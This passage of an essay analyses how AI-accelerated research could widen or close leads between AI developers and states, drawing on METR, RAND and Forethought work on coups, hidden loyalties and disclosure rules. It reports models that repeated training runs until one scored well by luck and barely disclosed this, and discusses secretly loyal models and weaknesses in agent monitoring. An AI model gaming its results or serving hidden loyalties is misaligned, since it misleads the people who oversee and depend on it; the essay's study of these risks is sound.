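With *w* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, research runs 3.6 times faster, so four months of it produce about 14 months' worth of progress, not the 40 that a tenfold speed-up of all the work would give. Even if AI did everything except the experiments instantly, research could run at most 5 times faster. If experiments make up half of the original research time, the limit is 2 times.

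*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could get around part of this limit by designing better experiments, reusing old data and replacing some experiments with simulations. It estimates a roughly even chance that AI doing AI research would keep accelerating progress without more chips. This would require each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance.

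Small differences in these returns matter a lot. Suppose the first doubling of performance takes six months. If each further doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 20 months, unless the software first reached some physical limit. If each takes 30% longer instead, progress keeps slowing, and the fourth doubling alone takes 13 months.

A follower can share in the speed-up if it can buy or steal the leader's model, or build one as good, but it may have fewer chips to run the model on. With the shares of compute given earlier, the United States could run about seven times as many AI researchers as China. American research would be less than seven times as fast as China's, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, for instance, it would be about 2.6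 times as fast.

### How much AI research AI already does

In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). The share was below 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains how the company plans to track this share.

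If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, Anthropic's research would run only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with work that people lead would increase that speedup, but the time people spend checking its work would reduce it.

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' abilities, tried to estimate the speed directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their main finding, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

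The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If rivals did not speed up, Anthropic would make as much progress in four months as the old pace would produce in 4.4 to 11.6 months. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster, so it evidently worries about the leaks that Hanson's argument relies on.

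METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a sign that AI could be fully improving itself within a year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. These extrapolations rest on a single doubling of research speed, and the size of that speedup is uncertain, so they are much less well supported than the finding that research has sped up.

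METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. On this task, then, a follower whose model was four months behind would have worked at just over half the leader's speed. But this was only one task, and participants could easily measure whether they were succeeding, which isn't true of most research.

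AI models do much worse when they have to carry out a whole research project alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new method for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither AI model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

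Both models also exaggerated their success. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well by luck, and they disclosed this briefly or not at all in their reports. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training, but they also failed to match it. Good research therefore takes more than the right idea, and a company that handed all of its research to these models would spend a lot of time checking false results.

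These findings are compatible. AI can make human researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments, even if it can't yet choose a promising direction and follow it to the end. Because of that limitation, the present speed-up is probably closer to twofold than tenfold. Other developers are speeding up too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents are speeding up the company's research, though unevenly. Anthropic's lead therefore isn't growing as fast as it would if only Anthropic were speeding up.

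### What unreleased models hide

A developer can use a new model for research before releasing it, so the lag between released models may not be the lag that matters here. The two are related by

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If the public lag is seven months, the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, the true lag is ten months.

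OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. Followers can wait even longer to learn about a new model. DeepMind held back Gopher for a year.

Some recent release delays have been partial. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI, like Anthropic with Mythos Preview, initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners". Each company's researchers could use its model while most of its rivals could not.

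Nobody outside the companies has published a measurement of how far ahead the best unreleased model is. METR's staff saw performance data for Anthropic's unreleased models, but not for every competitor's, and they could publish only part of what they learned. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development inside a company. Past delays suggest that the true lead could be several months longer than the public one, but there is too little evidence to give a precise figure.

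The hidden part of the lead would matter more as research sped up. A four-month delay in release hides four months of progress at today's pace, but if research were ten times faster, it would hide the equivalent of forty. A leader would also have more reason to delay releasing its models, since rivals could use them in their own research or distil them. But companies need the revenue from selling their best models, unless investors or a government cover their costs.

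### RAND's model of a lead that widens by itself

A lead could also widen through the economy, even without AI that improves itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, RAND, February 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this might happen between two blocs, a leader and a follower. Both produce goods with capital, human workers and AI workers, and the AI can do any job a person can.

The model tracks the gap between the blocs in four main quantities:

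- *x*, the quality of their technology
- *z*, how widely they use AI
- *h*, the chips, data centres and energy they have for running it
- *y*, their income per person

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. When investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap equals *x* + *z*. When investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to reach that value.

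Three equations give the change in the gaps per year.

d*x*/d*t* = φ + λ₁*x* + β · min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ · max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) represents the leader's head start, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, the outcome depends on the other terms.

If λ₁ is negative, the follower copies the leader's technology and the gap closes. If λ₁ is positive, better AI speeds up AI research by more than copying can offset, and the technology gap grows faster as it widens. The study calls this an intelligence explosion. λ₂ and λ₃ are always negative in the model, because uses for AI become saturated and followers build their own data centres. The τ term slows the leader when it wants to use more AI than its hardware can run.

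The gap can widen even if λ₁ is negative. One way is a "development flywheel", in which using AI produces lessons that improve it (β), and better AI gets more use (ρ). When hardware is plentiful, the flywheel wins if

β · ρ > λ₁ · λ₂

For example, suppose *x* and *z* are equal and λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2. If β and ρ are 0.1, both gaps shrink by about 10% a year and halve every seven years. If β and ρ are 0.3, the gaps grow by 10% a year and double every seven years. Because the gaps are logarithms, a twofold lead then becomes fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold after fourteen.

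The other way is for the leader to spend its extra income on hardware (μ). More hardware lets it use more AI, which improves the technology and raises its income again. A shortage of chips and electricity slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead, because the poorer follower can't afford to build as much.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different parameter values and counted how often the gap was still widening and the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If two blocs start out equal, reaching that ratio in 20 years requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year. Sytsma used the 100-fold mark as a convenient threshold for an extreme outcome and found similar patterns with other thresholds.

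The table averages the results for fast and slow investment.

| Length of head start | Gap tends to close | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

Roughly 40% to 60% of runs reached the threshold, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. A longer head start increased that share but had almost no effect on how often the gap closed. In this model, whether a lead lasts depends on the feedback loops, and its initial length mainly affects how large it becomes.

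Of the runs that reached the threshold, 96% had a positive λ₁, meaning that AI capability was driving its own growth. The other 82 reached it without this, 80 through investment in hardware and two through the flywheel alone. In an online summary of the study, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time of about 10 years for runs with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years for the others. The fastest run took three years.

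Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response, restricting the leader's chips and slowing its construction of new capacity, kept the gap below 100-fold in 93% of runs without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of runs with one. Acting earlier helped more than acting more forcefully.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

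The 40% to 60% figure depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so it is not an estimate of how likely a permanent lead is. Sytsma used wide ranges and gave every value in them the same chance of being drawn. For λ₁ the range was −0.30 to 0.50, and that choice alone meant five eighths of the runs could be expected to include an intelligence explosion.

About 78% of runs with a positive λ₁ reached the threshold, compared with 5–6% of the others. Lowering the chance of a positive λ₁ to 10%, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, would reduce the share of all runs that reach the threshold from 51% to about 13%.

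The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on Sytsma's guess that the leader keeps a quarter of its software speed-up after leaks let rivals copy what they can. If the leader kept only an eighth, the limit would be about 0.26. Bostrom and Hanson disagree about how much the leader would keep, so the model can't settle their argument.

β and ρ each ranged from 0 to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that there is no historical evidence for either. At the midpoint of both ranges, β · ρ is 0.25. But λ₁ and λ₂, which represent the forces that restore balance, can't go below −0.30 and −0.36, so their product is at most 0.108. When hardware is plentiful, the gap therefore tends to widen unless the feedback between using and improving AI is weaker than these ranges suggest.

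The model also keeps its parameters constant for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder to catch up as the gap grew, fewer runs would diverge, and in those that did, the gap would grow large but eventually level off. The model leaves out alliances and other countries, and it assumes that AI stays under control. Its most useful result is that a short head start can become permanent if AI capability speeds up its own growth and spreads to followers too slowly, while the slower economic routes rarely produce an extreme gap on their own.

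### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

A state that expected to fall permanently behind might attack the leader's AI project instead of trying to catch up. Supporters of a theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think this threat already deters the great powers. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. MAIM's supporters expect that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres.

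A serious weakness of MAIM is that it depends on a rival knowing when to act. Satellite images can show missile sites and large data centres, but not whether the software in a data centre has begun to improve itself. METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's own data and still couldn't tell whether progress was 1.1 or 2.9 times as fast as before. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so its government might strike too late, or start a war over a project that was making no real progress.

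Sabotage might also delay a leader less than its supporters hope. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient and compute grows fivefold each year, the formula in the first section implies that losing half its compute would set a leader back by ln 2 / ln 15 years, or about three months. Losing 90% would set it back about ten months. The smaller loss could cancel a typical lead today, but neither would cancel a lead equal to forty months of progress. A rival would therefore have to strike early, when it had the least evidence of any danger. A nuclear-armed leader might also treat an attack on most of its data centres as an act of war.

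## What rivals' catching up would do to prevent an AI-assisted seizure of power

A foreign government can threaten to bomb the AI leader's data centres, but it can do little to help people whose own president or largest AI company uses AI to take power at home. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, analyses how a few people, or even one, could do this in an established democracy.

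Until now, coups have needed many people's cooperation. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers still got in, and they voted against martial law less than three hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it said the vote had been possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

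Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group do without such people or overpower them:

- A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only their leader.
- The head of an AI company builds a hidden loyalty into models that the army or the government later uses.
- A few insiders have sole use of a model with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

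If rivals catch up sooner, insiders have sole use of the best model for less time. This does much less to prevent a seizure of power that relies on hidden loyalties or obedient AI soldiers.

### AI in place of people who could refuse

A president who wants to ignore an election result needs police officers to make arrests, clerks to issue orders and soldiers to guard the television stations. If AI does these jobs and follows the president's instructions, the president has far fewer people to persuade. The AI only has to be good enough for the work and connected to the weapons and the files, even if it isn't the best in the world.

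A rival developer that catches up doesn't take those weapons away from the president. It may even help the president, who then has a choice of suppliers. The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows how this could work, even if no one involved was planning a coup. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

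A developer's refusal restrains a government only if the government can't get a comparable model elsewhere. If rivals were a few months behind, Anthropic's refusal could set the army back by a few months at most. If Anthropic were two years ahead, its refusal would restrain the army much more, but the country would then depend on one company's good intentions.

### Loyalties hidden in a model

Suppose the chief executive of Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, secretly has a model trained to serve their own interests. The model behaves normally in every test, and the army installs it in its drones. Three months later, Alder's rival Birch finishes an equally good model, but the drones still run Alder's. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, so the danger could last long after the technical lead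 has gone.

A short lag between the leading developer and its rivals helps indirectly, by making it easier to buy from several developers. If three companies each supply a third of an army's drones, a secret loyalty built in by one company affects only a third of them. The army gives up little capability by splitting its purchases when rivals are three months behind, but if they were two years behind, its generals would probably insist on having the best model everywhere.

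Buying from several companies works only if their models are independent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose whether a model they use in-house is a variant of one they sell, partly to make it easier to trace how behaviour passes from one generation of models to the next.

### A plot that needs six months

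Now suppose that a few executives at Alder get a new model and need six months of its work to break into government networks and prepare to take control. Birch is loyal to the government. Once Birch has an equally good model, it can find the break-ins and undo any further work. The table shows what happens both if Birch's model can start at once and if the government first needs two months to connect the model to its networks.

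| Lag | Birch's model starts at once | Birch's model needs two months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | The plot fails halfway | The plot fails one month short |
| 6 months | The plot succeeds just in time | The plot succeeds with two months to spare |
| 12 months | The plot succeeds with six months to spare | The plot succeeds with eight months to spare |

If a plot to seize power takes six months, cutting rivals' lag from twelve months to six gives the plotters less room for error but doesn't stop them, while cutting it to three months does. Nobody knows how long a real plot would take, or therefore which reductions in the lag would matter. If AI sped up the plotters' work tenfold, six months of work would take 18 days, and rivals three weeks behind would catch up too late to stop them.

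The lag in the table is measured from when the plotters can first use the model, rather than from its public release. If Alder keeps the model to itself for four months before releasing it, the plot can succeed even with a public lag of three months.

Insiders can have an advantage even when anyone can buy the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often work in-house with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They can also let these versions run code on company servers or start training runs. A ministry that buys the public version gets the same underlying model with its safeguards on, and it might refuse to help investigate an attack.

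### Equal models with unequal compute

The table assumes that Birch can cancel out Alder's work as soon as Birch's model is as good as Alder's. But if Alder had ten times as much compute, it could run ten copies of its model for each copy Birch runs.

Suppose the plot needs six months of work by all of Alder's copies, and each of Birch's copies can undo the work of *k* of them. If the lag is *L* months, with *L* below 6 and *k* below 10, the plot takes

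*T* = *L* + (6 − *L*) / (1 − *k*/10)

With a three-month lag and *k* = 1, Alder has done half the work when Birch catches up. It then continues at 90% of its earlier speed and finishes after 6.3 months in total. Birch delays the plot by about ten days, whereas it would have stopped the plot if the two companies had equal compute. With a lag of six or twelve months, the plot is over by the time Birch catches up, so Birch's compute makes no difference.

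The result changes if defence is easier than attack. If each of Birch's copies can undo the work of five of Alder's, the plot takes nine months, and if each can undo the work of ten, it never succeeds. In hacking, defenders may have such an advantage in some cases, since fixing a flaw once stops every attacker from using it. In other cases, the attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

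*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of AI workers the world can run grows about 25-fold a year, because the compute for running them grows 2.5-fold and each worker comes to need a tenth as much. At that rate, an organisation with a tenth of Alder's compute would need ln 10 / ln 25 years, or almost nine months, to run as many copies of the model as Alder runs now, and Alder would be running more by then. A legislature that wants to check a powerful AI company therefore needs a reserved share of computing power as well as permission to use the model.

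### Spreading capability as a check on power

The case for helping rivals catch up is that people may soon need AI to protect themselves from AI. Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence that if automated research greatly widened the leading company's advantage, the police and the army might have to rely on that company's AI for protection against the company itself. The company might also keep the AI to itself and use it to design weapons that could threaten the US military.

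If several organisations have comparable models, this dependence is weaker, and nobody has to guess which will turn out to be dangerous. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries, and spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democracies.

The case against spreading the models widely is that criminals would get them too. A model that can detect a break-in at a ministry can usually help a gang carry one out. Published weights would also reach rulers in countries with weak courts and legislatures. An opposition party there could download the same model as the secret police, but it would have no cameras, prisons or access to tax records.

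A close race also leaves less time for safety. A developer with a six-month lead can spend three months testing a model and still be first, but a developer with a one-month lead would fall two months behind. Cotra acknowledges this conflict and adds that it would be hard to keep several companies exactly level.

Both cases have merit, but the case for spreading capability doesn't require giving it to everyone. In the example, the government needed only one trustworthy organisation with a comparable model and enough compute. Equipping a few well-placed defenders could provide most of the protection against an insider plot, with much less risk of misuse than publishing the weights.

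### Sharing access without publishing weights

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their strongest models with several independent parties, which could include the legislature, the courts, outside auditors and even competitors. These parties would use the models through an online service and never receive the weights. Anthropic did something similar for cyber defence when it gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview.

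Under such a rule, the plotters' head start would depend much less on how fast rivals can train models. If Alder had to give a legislative security office access within one month, the executives would have the model to themselves for at most one month, even if Birch were a year behind. The office would still need enough compute and staff to use the model well.

Because Alder would run the service, it could read the office's queries, supply a weaker version of the model or cut off access on the day of the coup. An independent data centre could run the model instead, but this would increase the risk of theft. Sharing also offers no protection against a plot led by the president if all the recipients answer to the president.

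Cotra proposes a broader rule requiring companies to offer every model they use in-house for sale to anyone. This would prevent a company from choosing only friendly recipients. But if applied strictly, the rule would have put Mythos Preview on general sale in April 2026, when few of the flaws the model could find had been repaired. A company could also technically comply while charging a price that only a few customers could afford. Giving vetted buyers access immediately and everyone else access after a fixed delay might keep most of the rule's benefit.

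Cotra also wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. This would help against obedient AI soldiers and hidden loyalties, which a shorter lag does little to prevent. The training would be hardest to apply in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about the law. Both of Cotra's proposals would need an outside organisation to check that companies comply.

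### Disclosing the models a company uses in-house

Other branches of government can't ask for access to a model they don't know about. Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about the models they use for research and other sensitive work. Several items would be useful for spotting a plot:

- how far a model's abilities exceed those of the public models, for example in hacking
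- what share of the company's internal AI use runs on it
- how many employees have access, and how senior they are
- how long it works without human direction
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews

If a model's hacking ability jumped suddenly and only a handful of senior people had access to it, that would be a reason to ask questions. It wouldn't prove wrongdoing, since a careful company might restrict a dangerous model in the same way.

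Disclosure can speed up a race. If Alder reveals that it has moved much of its compute to internal research, Birch may do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving the details privately to regulators or auditors. Anthropic, for example, has published an estimate that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, without revealing how it divides its compute. Confidential reports protect trade secrets but leave the public relying on the recipients. A report to an agency the president controls is of little use if the president is part of the plot.

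Inspectors can find things that a company's own report would miss. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. According to Ferguson's *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside "embedded evaluators" at all frontier companies. Kwon and Casper compare the present AI rules with those for US nuclear power plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

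### What current rules require

Some laws already cover models that a company hasn't released, but mainly by requiring paperwork. California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are usually due every three months, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

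The law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits a coup poorly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the risk must involve a material contribution to either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. A group that took over the government without bloodshed might cause neither.

| Rule | Status | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
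| California's SB 53 | In force | Regular risk summaries for internal use, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Nobody independently checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, registration of developers | Registration doesn't reveal which models a developer has |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force for general-purpose models | Reports on how a model is used, including in developing other models | Detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
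| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed in the US Congress in 2025 | Government access to code, data and weights | Enforcement begins only when a company releases a system |

Most of the table comes from Kwon and Casper's comparison of the four frameworks. They found no whistleblower protection in New York's law. This matters because a chief executive would probably need engineers to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system, and one of them might want to report it.

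AI companies added voluntary commitments in an accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the accord is only "morally binding", leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. None of these laws or commitments requires a developer to let a court, a legislature or a competitor use its best internal model.

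### How likely is a sudden seizure?

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, argues that it is very hard to seize a modern army with AI. He points out that the United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and that most of their equipment has human operators and no internet connection. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it even if they controlled the whole internet. The armed forces also change slowly. Their nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

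Steckler writes about AI that acts on its own, but executives trying to overthrow a government from outside would face the same obstacles. These obstacles apply less to a president, who already commands the troops and can order them to adopt new systems. But for now, the people who operate the equipment can refuse, as some South Korean soldiers in effect did. How long that safeguard lasts depends more on how fast armies replace people than on how soon Birch catches up with Alder.

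*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) also attributes most of the danger to governments. It estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because the company's own government could see the threat and stop it. The numbers rest largely on gut feeling, as nonplus acknowledges, but the reason for rating company-led routes less likely is plausible.

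If nonplus is right, faster catching up would do little about the two largest risks. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, so a rival's success is the danger. In the other, an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Competitors with equally good models could help resist them, but the elected leader might be able to shut those competitors down. In June 2026, for example, the US government's export controls led Anthropic to switch off two of its own models for everyone.

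### Losing influence without a coup

A small group might not need a coup to take power. In an interview with Qureshi for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and voters grow richer, while a few oligarchs with powerful AI decide foreign policy, steer investment and shape what people believe. Unlike a coup, this would give lawmakers no single moment when they could rush to parliament to stop it.

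Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. Governments have had to respond to their citizens partly because they need their labor, taxes and military service. If AI does most of the work and a government gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, it has less reason to care what its citizens want. Citizens could try to use the government to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence it too.

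A shorter lag between the leading AI developers and their rivals would do nothing to stop employers from replacing human workers with AI, and might speed it up. When many developers sell comparable models, AI labour gets cheaper, and employers that keep their human staff find it harder to compete with those that don't. This replacement is still far from complete, since AI helped with only 6.3% of American working hours in spring 2026.
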